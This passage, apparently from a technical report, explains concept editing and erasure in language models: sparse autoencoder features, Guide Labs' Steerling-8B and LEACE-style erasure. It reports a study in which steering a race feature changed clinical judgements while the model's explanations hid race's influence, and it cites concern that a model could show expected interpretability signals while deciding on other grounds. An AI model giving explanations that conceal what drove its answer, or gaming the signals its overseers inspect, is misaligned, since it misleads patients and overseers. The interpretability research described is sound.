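The *encoder* of a sparse autoencoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, which holds one value per feature and consists almost entirely of zeros. The *decoder* turns that list back into ĥ, an approximation of the original activation. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, write the two steps as

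z = σ(h·W_enc + b_enc)

ĥ = z·W_dec + b_dec

The function σ typically replaces negative values with zero. Each row of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one feature. The reconstruction ĥ is therefore the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's value, plus a fixed starting point b_dec. Training adjusts the weights to make this quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁

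The left-hand term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature values, so a larger β pushes the autoencoder to use fewer features.

An editor switches a feature off by setting its value in z to zero before decoding. On the graph paper, suppose the diabetes feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The encoder computes the activation's score along that direction, subtracts 3 and replaces a negative result with zero. Without the mention of diabetes, the dinner question scores 3 and the feature's value is 0. With the mention it scores 8 and the value is 5. Suppose also that a cooking feature with the direction (0.8, −0.6) has the value 4 in both cases, and that b_dec is (1.8, 2.4). The decoder then gives:

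- without the mention, 4 × (0.8, −0.6) + (1.8, 2.4) = (5, 0)
- with the mention, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 4 × (0.8, −0.6) + (1.8, 2.4) = (8, 4)

Setting the diabetes feature to zero gives (5, 0) in both cases, the same result as an affine edit with a well-chosen target. If the encoder's threshold is set correctly, zero is the neutral value for a feature that is usually off, so there is no need to choose a target.

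Training produces features identified only by number, so another language model usually labels each one after reading passages that activate it strongly and passages that do not activate it at all. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, found that labels from Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues features, could be badly wrong on hospital notes. One feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B responded to heart valve replacements and tube changes, but its label was "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs". Another was labelled as being about highway development, but it responded to words such as "bypass" and was related to blood flow.

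Ahsan and Wallace therefore had Llama 3.1 70B write a new label for each feature from the ten clinical passages that activated it most and ten that did not activate it. They scored each label by how well it predicted which other passages would activate the feature. A search for "diabetes" in a general-purpose list could likewise miss the feature that a model uses in a medical conversation.

### Missing, split and shared features

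A reconstruction is never exact. Suppose the penalty on feature values shrinks the diabetes feature from 5 to 4. Subtracting 4 × (0.6, 0.8) from the original activation (8, 4) gives (5.6, 0.8), which scores 4 along the diabetes direction instead of the normal 3, so one-fifth of the mention's effect remains. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction would remove that remainder, but it would also remove everything else the autoencoder failed to capture, so the answers may change for reasons unrelated to diabetes. A fair test therefore includes a run that uses the reconstruction with no feature switched off.

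The autoencoder may also spread one concept over several features. Because training penalizes using many features at once, it may produce one feature for diabetes in recipes and another for diabetes in clinic letters. Liu and colleagues found signs of such splitting in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. They ranked features by how differently they behaved in wanted and unwanted texts, then steered with varying numbers of them, from the top 100 to the top 1,500. Adding features helped at first, but the gains levelled off or reversed. In another test, they kept the top 50 and drew 50 more at random from the next 100. Some of the resulting sets worked better than the top 100.

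Several low-ranked features pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe for the same concept. When Liu and colleagues added the close neighbours of high-ranked features, the success rate for making Llama's text less toxic rose from 80.8% to 85.3% with one ranking method, though most other gains were smaller. Switching off only the feature labelled "diabetes" may therefore leave its neighbours active, but editing hundreds of features loses the simplicity of switching off a single named one.

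A single feature can also respond to several concepts. Ahsan and Wallace looked for a feature for White patients in the middle layers of Gemma 2, but found only features that responded to any use of the word "white", including in "white blood cell". Switching one of these off could affect how the model interprets a blood test.

A feature's label may accurately describe what activates it but not how it affects the output. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, found a feature that responds to months after a day, as in "1st of January". Adding its direction made the model write the digits of years. A year often comes next in a date, but this effect would be hard to predict from the label "months". Similarly, a feature that responds to "type 1" might do little except make the model more likely to write "diabetes", in which case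 switching it off would hardly change a dinner suggestion.

The list of features also depends on chance. According to Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), recent work found that autoencoders trained from different random starting points produce different features, and that random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on some tests of detecting and editing concepts. Guide Labs develops a competing approach and stands to benefit from this criticism, but anyone who switches off a feature should still check that the result holds with a second autoencoder.

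### Race in hospital notes

Ahsan and Wallace tested whether features could expose and remove the influence of a patient's race. They used the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features, applied to the middle layer. From MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records, they took one discharge summary for each adult patient who had reported being Black or White. Only 4.3% of these notes mentioned race. They recorded each feature's highest value in each summary and trained a probe to predict race from these values, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero.

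In both models, the most predictive feature had a label about African-American ethnicity. Its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random Black patient's note above a random White patient's, was 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one. Guessing would give 0.5, so the feature carries information about race but is a weak classifier on its own. It responded to "Black" and "African-American", and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and altercations with police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b.

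They then increased the feature's value while the models read 500 accounts of hospital stays. The models had to state the patient's race, judge whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and explain the answer. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Increasing a feature for White patients instead lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 points in the larger one. None of the explanations gave race as a reason. In one example, the steered model listed the patient as African American but attributed its "yes" to stress, anxiety and medication for a mental health condition.

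The increases are probably larger than a neutral choice of settings would have produced, because Ahsan and Wallace picked the steering strength that gave the most "yes" answers relative to a measure of how unnatural the text was. The feature for White patients was also in a later layer, so it is an imperfect control. Still, the experiment shows that steering a race feature can change a clinical judgement, and that the model's own explanation may not reveal the feature's influence.

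To test removal, Ahsan and Wallace asked the models to invent short case histories of patients with a given condition and to include each patient's race. They generated 500 histories for each condition and counted the Black patients. They compared setting the feature to zero with adding an instruction to avoid demographics that merely reflect stereotypes.

| Condition and model | Black patients, no edit | With the instruction | With the feature at zero |
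|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 99% | 84% | 73% |

The edit beat the instruction every time, but the test favoured the edit because Ahsan and Wallace chose conditions that activated the feature strongly. They also replaced the activations with edited reconstructions and did not report a run with unedited ones, so reconstruction error may account for part of the fall in the share. A lower share is also not always better, because fibroids are more common among Black women and the right share in invented cases depends on what the cases are for.

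### The same edit on realistic decisions

In the four more realistic tasks, the model made decisions based on patients' details. In three, it read 223 to 437 hospital notes and judged whether each patient was at risk of a condition. In the fourth, it decided whether to offer pain medication in 100 pairs of cases, all of which warranted it. Each case came in a Black and a White version, and the pain cases also used names associated with each group. Ahsan and Wallace ran the pain task on both models, for a total of five tests.

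They measured each decision by the model's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". This yes/no gap is the logarithm of the odds of "Yes". The *racial gap* is how much higher the yes/no gap is for the Black version than for the White one. A racial gap of 0.15 means the odds of "Yes" are about 16% higher for the Black patient, and a gap of 0.51 means they are about 67% higher. All five racial gaps were statistically significant.

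Ahsan and Wallace selected every feature whose new clinical label concerned race or ethnicity, then removed false matches by hand. This left seven features in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. They set all of these features to zero and compared the result with that of instructing the model not to make assumptions based on the patient's race.

| Task and model | Racial gap before | Change in the yes/no gap with features at zero | Change in the racial gap with features at zero | Result of the instruction |
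|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse, 2B | 0.15 | 0.8% | None | Overcorrected |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy, 2B | 0.18 | 1.1% | Fell by 0.03 | Reduced the racial gap |
| Uterine fibroids, 9B | 0.51 | 2.9% | Fell by 0.05 | Reduced the racial gap |
| Pain medication, 2B | 0.17 | 0.01% | None | Reduced the racial gap |
| Pain medication, 9B | −0.20 | 0.3% | None | Reduced the racial gap |

The change in the racial gap is better evidence of whether the edit worked than the percentage change in the yes/no gap, which can be small even if the edit succeeds. If a model's yes/no gap is 10 and its racial gap is 0.15, an edit could remove the whole racial gap while changing the yes/no gap by only 1.5%. The racial gap changed little in these tests. It fell by about a sixth for high blood pressure and a tenth for fibroids, and did not fall in the other three. Editing five layers instead of one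 brought no improvement.

The instruction did better in four of the five tests. On cocaine abuse, it overcorrected, making the model more likely to answer "Yes" for White patients. A user who tells a chatbot to ignore their diabetes might similarly get advice biased in the opposite direction.

### Are race and illness entangled?

Ahsan and Wallace suggest that a model may represent race in a few places when the task is simple, but spread it out and mix it with clinical concepts when the task is realistic. They did not test this, but if it is true, no edit could remove race without also damaging medical knowledge.

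Their own results count against the idea that the race features also carried clinical information the decision needed. If they had, setting them to zero should have disturbed the diagnosis. But the yes/no gap changed by at most 2.9%, so these features contributed little to the decision, whether about race or about illness. Other features, with clinical labels, may still carry the information about race, and an editor who looks only for labels about race would miss them.

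The contrast between the tasks also has a simpler explanation. To invent a patient, the model has to write down a race, and a feature tied to the term "African-American" plausibly makes that term more likely. In the diagnosis task, the race is already in the note, and the edit has to stop it from affecting a judgement about something else. A feature can influence which race the model names without influencing that judgement. Features also failed to isolate race in Tripathy and Buckmann's mortgage applications, which contained no clinical concepts that could be entangled with race.

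The autoencoder may also be a cause. Its reconstruction error may contain some of the information about race, or it may have split race into features whose labels do not mention race. Its makers also trained it on the base version of Gemma 2, while Ahsan and Wallace tested the version trained to follow instructions.

A further experiment could narrow this down by running the model twice on the Black version of a note, once with only the feature values swapped in from the White version and once with only the reconstruction error swapped in. If only the feature swap closed the racial gap, the missing influence would be in the features. Swapping smaller groups of features would then show whether it was in the clinical ones.

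The problem is probably worse for diabetes, because diabetes is itself a clinical concept. Ahsan and Wallace edited information about a patient described in a document, so their study does not show whether any feature represents the user being ill.

### Features compared with prompts

In 2024, before the hospital study, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias. At moderate strengths, this changed how biased its answers were with little loss of general ability. But the features' labels did not reliably predict their effects. For example, increasing a feature for awareness of gender bias also increased bias about age. Increasing a feature for neutrality reduced bias in nine categories, which suggests that strengthening a general quality of the answer can work better than finding the feature for one attribute.

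AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, tested how well different methods could make Gemma 2 write about a chosen concept while still answering the request fluently. Prompting worked better than every method that edited activations, and sparse autoencoder features were not competitive.

Part of that poor performance came from the choice of features. Later in 2025, Arad and colleagues argued that researchers should select features by their effect on the output rather than by the text that activates them. Features selected this way steered two to three times as well and were competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Ahsan and Wallace used the same group's steering procedure for their belligerence test.

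Liu and colleagues' results also strengthen the case for editing features over other edits. In Llama 2 7B, all four of their feature-based methods outperformed edits based on the difference between average activations at changing sentiment, reducing toxicity and resolving conflicts between the model's knowledge and a supplied text. In Gemma 2 2B, the feature-based methods did better on sentiment and toxicity but not on knowledge conflicts. These comparisons used hundreds of features at once and didn't test prompts, so they don't contradict AxBench's main result.

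Chalnev and colleagues had already used an autoencoder differently, to measure the effects of steering. They steered Gemma 2 2B with 50,000 directions, ran each text it produced back through the model and recorded how the features had changed. They then fitted a formula that predicts these changes and used it to build directions that would raise one target feature and little else. On nine topics, such as weddings and London, these directions averaged 0.36 on a 0-to-1 scale that combined relevance to the topic with coherence. Steering with the difference between averages scored 0.22, and steering with the feature's own direction scored 0.13. Someone removing the influence of diabetes from a model's answers could use features in this way to see what else the edit changes, even if no single feature is worth switching off.

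Nearly all of these tests added a concept instead of removing one. But the hospital study compared removal with a prompt, and the result depended on the task.

### A model trained with named concepts

Guide Labs tried to avoid labelling features after training. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters that learned labelled concepts during training. To get the labels, the company had language models tag millions of passages, grouped similar tags and merged the groups into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion passages of training text with these concepts.

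About 8% of the concepts concern medicine, and 38 refer to demographic groups. In a small study of 34 concepts, people rated the company's labels 3.98 out of 5 for fit and labels written by other people 3.50. The smaller model was less reliable at deciding where the concepts applied. A judge model rated the concepts that the smaller model assigned to new passages an average of 2.94 out of 5 for relevance.

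Steerling processes text through 32 layers of an ordinary kind, though it fills in masked tokens in blocks of up to 64 instead of writing one at a time. After the last layer, an extra module splits the final activation h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the directions of the *known*, or labelled, concepts, each multiplied by a value between 0 and 1 that measures how active the concept is. Similarly, u is a sum over 101,196 *unknown* concepts, which the model learns without labels during training, and ε is whatever the two sums don't capture. In the finished version, each prediction uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* describes identifying unknown concepts by the words they promote most, which amounts to labelling them after training, as is done with a sparse autoencoder's features.

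The model converts the three parts directly into a score for each token y, using a list of numbers W_y that belongs to that token:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

Because this step involves only multiplication and addition, each concept's contribution to each score can be calculated exactly. If the concept "diabetes" adds 0.8 to the score of "carbohydrate", removing it at this point lowers the score by exactly 0.8. The effect of editing a sparse autoencoder in a middle layer can't be predicted this exactly, because later layers still transform the result.

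However, the certainty covers only the last step. The earlier layers may already have used the diagnosis to select a low-carbohydrate dinner before the activation reaches the module. The active concepts might then be vegetables and grilled fish, and removing "diabetes" would change the wording of the answer but not the choice of meal. The concepts also mostly describe what a passage is about, so "diabetes" would probably stand for text about anyone's diabetes rather than the fact that the user has it.

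### Suppressing a concept in Steerling-8B

Guide Labs' June report suppresses a concept by combining two edits. One subtracts the concept's direction from the activations of tokens the model has yet to fill in, starting at a chosen layer. This resembles the steering in the previous section, except that the model learned the direction in training, so nobody has to estimate it from paired conversations. The other edit is a mask on the final scores:

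new score(v) = score(v) − s × max(0, a_v)

The number a_v measures how strongly the concept's direction favours the token v, and s sets the strength. Without the max, the formula would raise the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. When the company tried plain subtraction on a concept about publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely.

The mask penalises the same tokens regardless of whom a sentence is about. This is useful in a cover letter, where it makes a stray reference to insulin less likely. But it could also suppress the advice to carry glucose in a marathon schedule, or the word "insulin" in an answer to a factual question. The subtraction in the earlier layers is more likely to change what the model recommends, though it could weaken medical knowledge that shares the concept's direction.

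*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), a Guide Labs post, describes a more direct method, which deletes one known concept's contribution inside the module. In its example, a tenant asks how to recover a deposit. The edit is meant to stop the model from mentioning landlord and tenant law, which would remove the most useful part of the answer. The post measures steering on 100 concepts, but only for adding them, not deleting them.

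Guide Labs' main figure involving suppression concerns safety. The company combined suppression with a method that copies the pattern of concepts from the reply "I cannot help with that" into the model's answer. *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that the share of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer then fell from 80% to 29%. This figure does not show the effect of suppression alone. It also counts refusals as successes, but a refusal would not help a user with diabetes who asks for a running schedule.

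### What Guide Labs measures

Guide Labs' June report tracks four properties of the concepts:

- how accurately the model detects known concepts in new text
- how far the known and unknown parts vary together
- how much of each token's score comes from concepts instead of the leftover
- how well the tokens a concept favours match its label

All four improved across smaller models trained with increasing amounts of computation. In the final Steerling-8B, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the size of the scores, and a judge model rated the match between tokens and labels 3.77 out of 5.

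The 87.6% includes the unknown concepts, so it does not show how much of a prediction depends on concepts with labels. The test of whether the two parts vary together detects only linear relationships, so it could miss information about diabetes that is present in both parts in a nonlinear form. All four measures are averages over many concepts or texts, so the result for one illness could be poor even when the average is good.

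The company also tested steering on 72 concepts, using a method similar to AxBench's. A judge model scored how clearly each text expressed the target concept and how well it read, both from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

| Method | Target concept | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
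| Steering, before further training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering expressed the concept more strongly than the prompt did, but the text read worse. Before Guide Labs trained the model further to respond to added concepts, about a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. The company associates this failure with less frequent concepts. Many illnesses are presumably among them. The further training brought steering's combined score almost level with the prompt's, but the prompt's score comes from the earlier version, and the training may have improved the model's response to prompts too. So there is no evidence that steering beats a prompt overall, even in a model built for steering. Like most of the earlier work, the test covers adding a concept, not suppressing one.

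Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven general benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for Llama 2 7B and 60.0% for Llama 3 8B, both of which were trained with more computation. Both Llama models are several generations old, so a user who chose Steerling for its labelled concepts would currently give up a good deal of ability.

### Information in the unlabelled part

The LessWrong post *Steerling-8B* objects that the model could appear interpretable even if its concepts had no causal effect on its decisions, because its training rewards it for matching the labels. The post compares this to "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it. The risk is that the model learns to produce the expected signals while basing its decisions on something else.

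Guide Labs' published work partly answers this. The known concepts affect the output because the model adds their contributions directly to the scores. The February announcement also reports that removing the leftover from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. On this evidence, the model uses the concepts to produce its answers and doesn't just display them alongside.

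This does not show that information about diabetes passes through the concept labelled "diabetes". It could pass through the unknown concepts, which the company's test left in place, or through the wrong known concept. The June report calls this second possibility *concept leakage* and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries information about gender. A concept for healthy eating might similarly carry the user's diagnosis. To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept values with the correct labels during the main training run, which left less room for hidden information. It phased this out in the later stage because no correct labels are available when people use the model.

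The leftover is also harder to do without than the benchmark result suggests. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design in which every prediction must go through concepts. But when the company trained a smaller model without the leftover, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with it. Guide Labs therefore kept the leftover in Steerling-8B. Even without it, unlabelled information could still affect predictions through the unknown concepts, which outnumber the known ones three to one.

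## Erasing an attribute with a mathematical guarantee

Switching off a feature or subtracting a direction may leave some information about diabetes in the activation, and neither method shows how much. Methods for *concept erasure* aim to prove a limit on what remains. The editor chooses a type of classifier, then transforms the activations so that no classifier of that type predicts the attribute better than always making the same guess. For linear classifiers, a formula achieves this exactly on the data used to build the edit. The strongest theorem covering all classifiers assumes that the attribute is unrelated to the information worth keeping, but diabetes is related to that information.

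### One projection after another

Deleting the direction that a diabetes probe reads disables that probe, but a newly trained one can often use another direction. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the step. Its method, *iterative nullspace projection*, trains a linear classifier, deletes the direction it uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and continues. The finished edit multiplies the activation by

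P = P_m … P₂P₁

where each P_i deletes the direction of one classifier.

The graph-paper example with a noisy first coordinate shows why this can be wasteful. Mentioning diabetes moves the average point by (3, 4), and the best classifier uses the direction (0.08, 1.00), approximately. After that direction is deleted, the two groups' averages still differ by about 2.7, so a second classifier can partly separate them. Deleting the second classifier's direction as well removes all the information in the points, because graph paper has only two dimensions.

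Real activations have more dimensions, but erasure can still remove many of them. *LEACE* (2023) describes an attempt to erase words' parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of the small language model BERT. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 of the 768 dimensions, and classifiers could still predict a word's part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

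Deleting (0.6, 0.8), the direction between the two averages, would have made the averages equal in one step. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested this on gender in word representations. One deletion hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of the older method, and it changed the similarities between other words less.

### Why equal averages stop a linear classifier

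The central theorem in *LEACE* explains that result. Linear classifiers fail exactly when every group has the same average activation.

A linear classifier computes a score w·h + b from an activation h, so a group's average score is the score of its average activation. If two groups have the same average activation, they also have the same average score under every linear classifier. The penalties used to train classifiers are normally *convex*, meaning that spreading scores out around their average never lowers the average penalty. So when the group averages match, a linear classifier can do no better than give everyone the same probability. If the averages differ, making the scores vary slightly along the direction of the difference lowers the penalty, so the classifier can do better than a constant guess.

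Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation over all groups. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the directions that then correlate with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two values, the formula simplifies to

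r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / w·Δ] Δ

where Δ is the difference between the groups' averages and w is the direction of the best linear classifier. LEACE thus measures the attribute along the best direction for reading it, but removes it along the difference between averages.

On the graph paper, with groups of equal size, LEACE moves both averages to μ, which is (6.5, 2). A conversation that mentions diabetes might lie at (11, 4), 3 units to the right of its group's average. An ideal edit would preserve that accidental difference and move the point to (9.5, 2). LEACE moves it to about (9.3, 1.8). The affine edit described earlier, with the midpoint as its target, moves it to (8.4, 0.6), so it destroys more unrelated information. Adding a fixed amount to every edited activation doesn't affect LEACE's guarantee, so an editor can still choose a neutral target, as with the affine edit.

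The *LEACE* experiments erased gender from BERT's representations of online biographies. A classifier's accuracy at naming the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap again, to 0.158. Erasing gender across the whole population did not make the classifier treat women and men in the same profession alike.

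### Same average, different groups

Suppose a single number represents each conversation. It is −1 or +1, equally often, if the user doesn't have diabetes, and −3 or +3, equally often, if the user does. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression gives every conversation a 50% probability of diabetes. But checking whether the absolute value exceeds 2 identifies the group every time.

A linear rule can still label more than half of the values correctly here. Calling everything above 2 "diabetes" gets three of the four right. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the average penalty in training, not the share of correct labels. Any linear score that rises towards +3 lowers the penalty for the diabetes case there, but it also adds a large penalty for the diabetes case at −3, which cancels the gain.

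A chatbot's later layers are not linear. For example, a feed-forward step can add max(0, h) and max(0, −h) to get the absolute value of h. Preventing linear classifiers from detecting the diagnosis therefore does not guarantee that these layers cannot use it.

Experiments on images show that nonlinear classifiers can still detect an attribute after LEACE. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), a nonlinear classifier identified patients' sex from LEACE-edited representations of chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.994, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to facial attributes in four image models. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, while nonlinear ones averaged 0.86 to 0.90.

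The linear scores are slightly above chance because the guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit. On new data, some linearly detectable information remains, and the amount grows with the number of dimensions and shrinks with the number of examples used to fit the edit. An edit for diabetes fitted to a few hundred conversations, each represented by 5,120 numbers, could leave a substantial amount of this information.

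Linear erasure may still be enough. *LEACE* cites evidence that networks usually represent concepts linearly. If so, the chatbot's later layers may not use a nonlinear trace. A new classifier can learn to exploit any trace the edit leaves, but those layers were trained before the edit.

### Removing every kind of dependence

To stop nonlinear classifiers too, an edit has to match more than the groups' averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) searches for a projection after which the groups' whole distributions look alike. Other methods minimise the *Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion* (HSIC), which measures how strongly smooth functions of the activation correlate with functions of the attribute. In the example above, squaring the numbers gives 1 for one group and 9 for the other, so HSIC would detect a dependence that comparing averages would miss. With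 a suitable choice of functions, HSIC is zero only when the activation and the attribute are independent, and then no classifier can beat a constant guess.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, built an edit on this measure. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

1. It trains a small network to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the output dependent on the original activation. If labels for a task such as naming professions are available, it also preserves dependence on those.
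2. It rewrites the output using functions that line up with the information worth keeping and have no correlation with the attribute. This makes the next round easier.

After Obliviator erased an attribute from representations of biographies and tweets, nonlinear classifiers could predict that attribute only about as well as chance, while the best earlier methods left them 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. But there was no proof that Obliviator kept as much of the other information as possible.

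### Rebuilding the activation from an erased code

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, supplied such a proof for a simpler design. An encoder turns the activation x into a code z of 512 numbers. A decoder receives z together with the correct value of the attribute, c, and has to rebuild x. Training minimises

‖x − d(z, c)‖² + λ·HSIC(z, c)

averaged over the examples. Since the decoder gets the attribute for free, the code has no need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises any trace. The reconstruction term pushes everything else into the code. A larger λ erases more and usually preserves less.

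The theorem treats the activation X as a function of the attribute C and of everything else, U. It has three background assumptions:

- U and C are independent.
- Different combinations of U and C always produce different activations.
- The variables take discrete values, which simplifies the proof.

Suppose also that the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and that the code Z is independent of C. The theorem then states that

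I(X; Z) = H(X | C) = H(U)

I(X; Z) is the information the code Z contains about the activation X. H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once the attribute C is known. When Z is independent of C, I(X; Z) equals H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C). If X can be reconstructed perfectly from Z and C, the last term is zero, and the code contains as much information about the activation as it can without depending on the attribute. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) had already derived the same upper limit, H(X | C).

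The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the code is independent of the attribute. If it is, then by definition no classifier can recover the attribute from the code. The theorem shows that if reconstruction is also perfect, no information is lost unnecessarily. Simai and colleagues state that training may not meet either condition, so they tested how close it came.

One test used about 400,000 biographies, each labeled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions, to try to erase gender while keeping profession. Always guessing the more common gender is right 53.7% of the time. The table compares the methods at roughly equal levels of erasure.

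| Model | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The higher Obliviator figures come from the version that uses profession labels, which the new method doesn't use. Before erasure, profession accuracy was about 81% for BERT and 85% for DeepSeek, so near-complete erasure lowered it by 7 to 9 points. In Llama, classifiers could still predict gender with accuracy 9 points above chance.

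In the other tests, the method erased race from tweets while keeping information about either their sentiment or whether they mentioned another user. The race labels actually marked dialect, either African-American or Standard American English. The method matched the version of Obliviator that uses task labels on mentions, and did better than that version on sentiment when little dialect information remained.

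Simai and colleagues also tested directly, without a classifier, whether the code depended on dialect. With samples of 1,000 tweets, a statistical test detected no dependence in 20 attempts. With 5,000 tweets, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 attempts on one task and 10 of 20 on the other, so the code was not fully independent of dialect. In the unedited activations, however, the test detected dependence every time with only 1,000 tweets.

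### Diabetes and the information worth keeping

The assumption that U and C are independent means that the rest of a conversation gives no clue to the attribute, but a conversation about diabetes contains many such clues, including medicines, diet and symptoms.

In an invented example, 80 of 100 users with diabetes and 20 of 100 users without it want low-carbohydrate meals. If the code records every preference correctly, a classifier can use it to correctly guess whether a user has diabetes in 160 of the 200 cases. To be independent of diabetes, the code would have to mark the same share of both groups as wanting such meals. If it marks 50 in each, it is wrong about at least 30 people in each group. No other equal share gives fewer total errors, so full erasure means at least 60 wrong preferences. Insulin pumps are an even harder case because almost everyone who wears one has diabetes, so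 a fully erased code could contain almost no information about who wears one.

Akbari and colleagues suggest that part of the loss of useful information comes from how a model represents it. Obliviator kept more information about profession in newer models, which seem to separate it better from gender. A better model might likewise separate diabetes from diet, but no model can avoid the 60 errors in the example, because they follow from the numbers of users alone.

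He and colleagues measured this conflict on medical data. Using 19,237 chest X-rays, they tried to erase information about whether the patient had a chest tube while preserving signs of a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with such tubes. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. LEACE lowered a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731, and treated collapsed lungs became harder to detect than untreated ones. A nonlinear classifier's AUROC fell by only 0.021, so LEACE had mostly hidden the information from linear classifiers rather than removed it. The tube also remained detectable among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771.

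They then removed only the differences that remained between images with the same diagnosis. This raised the linear score for collapsed lungs to 0.865 and left the tube about as detectable within each diagnosis as before. However, the edit leaves in place any information about the tube that can be inferred from the diagnosis.

This narrower target is probably right for a user with diabetes. The edit would compare users who want the same diet and remove only what still distinguishes those with the diagnosis. The specification is similar, since it keeps the needs and preferences that a user states directly. But the method requires examples of every combination. Only 170 of the X-rays showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and conversations with people who wear an insulin pump but don't have diabetes would be even scarcer.

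Simai and colleagues simulated their own method in a case where the assumption fails. They built artificial activations from three hidden numbers and an attribute with four possible values. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how strongly the attribute depended on the first number. At every setting, classifiers trained on the erased code predicted the attribute with close to chance accuracy (25%). The second and third numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. Information about the first declined gradually as the setting rose, though most of it remained up to 0.5.

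The simulation suggests that erasing an attribute would remove little information about a trait weakly associated with it, as age is with diabetes. But the simulation linked the attribute to only one number in three. Diabetes is associated with several things that matter when planning dinner, and erasing it would also remove some information about each of them.

### From one embedding to a conversation

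In most of these experiments, software converts a finished text, such as a biography, into a single list of numbers called an *embedding*. It edits the embedding once and gives it to a classifier trained on edited embeddings. In a chatbot, the edit has to work across many tokens and layers, and nobody retrains the later layers after the edit. Small errors can also build up as the model writes.

*LEACE* includes an early attempt to erase a concept throughout a language model. The method, called *concept scrubbing*, fits one edit per layer, from first to last. It applies each edit before computing the next layer, because changing one layer alters the activations in all later ones. The researchers scrubbed parts of speech from seven models and measured how well the models predicted existing text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the figure rose from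 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Grammar depends heavily on parts of speech, so erasing diabetes would probably raise the figure much less. *LEACE* calls for tests on narrower concepts that also check how the model behaves.

Simai and colleagues also had models generate text with the edit in place. They first trained their autoencoder on activations from Qwen2.5-7B's final layer, using toxic and non-toxic prompts. When they replaced each activation with the decoder's non-toxic version, the generated text became unusable. Its *perplexity*, which measures how poorly the unedited model predicts a text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Rebuilding the activations without changing the toxicity value did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error rather than the removal of toxicity.

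They solved this by keeping the original activation and adding only the change that the decoder makes when the attribute switches from c to c′:

h′ = h + β[d(z, c′) − d(z, c)]

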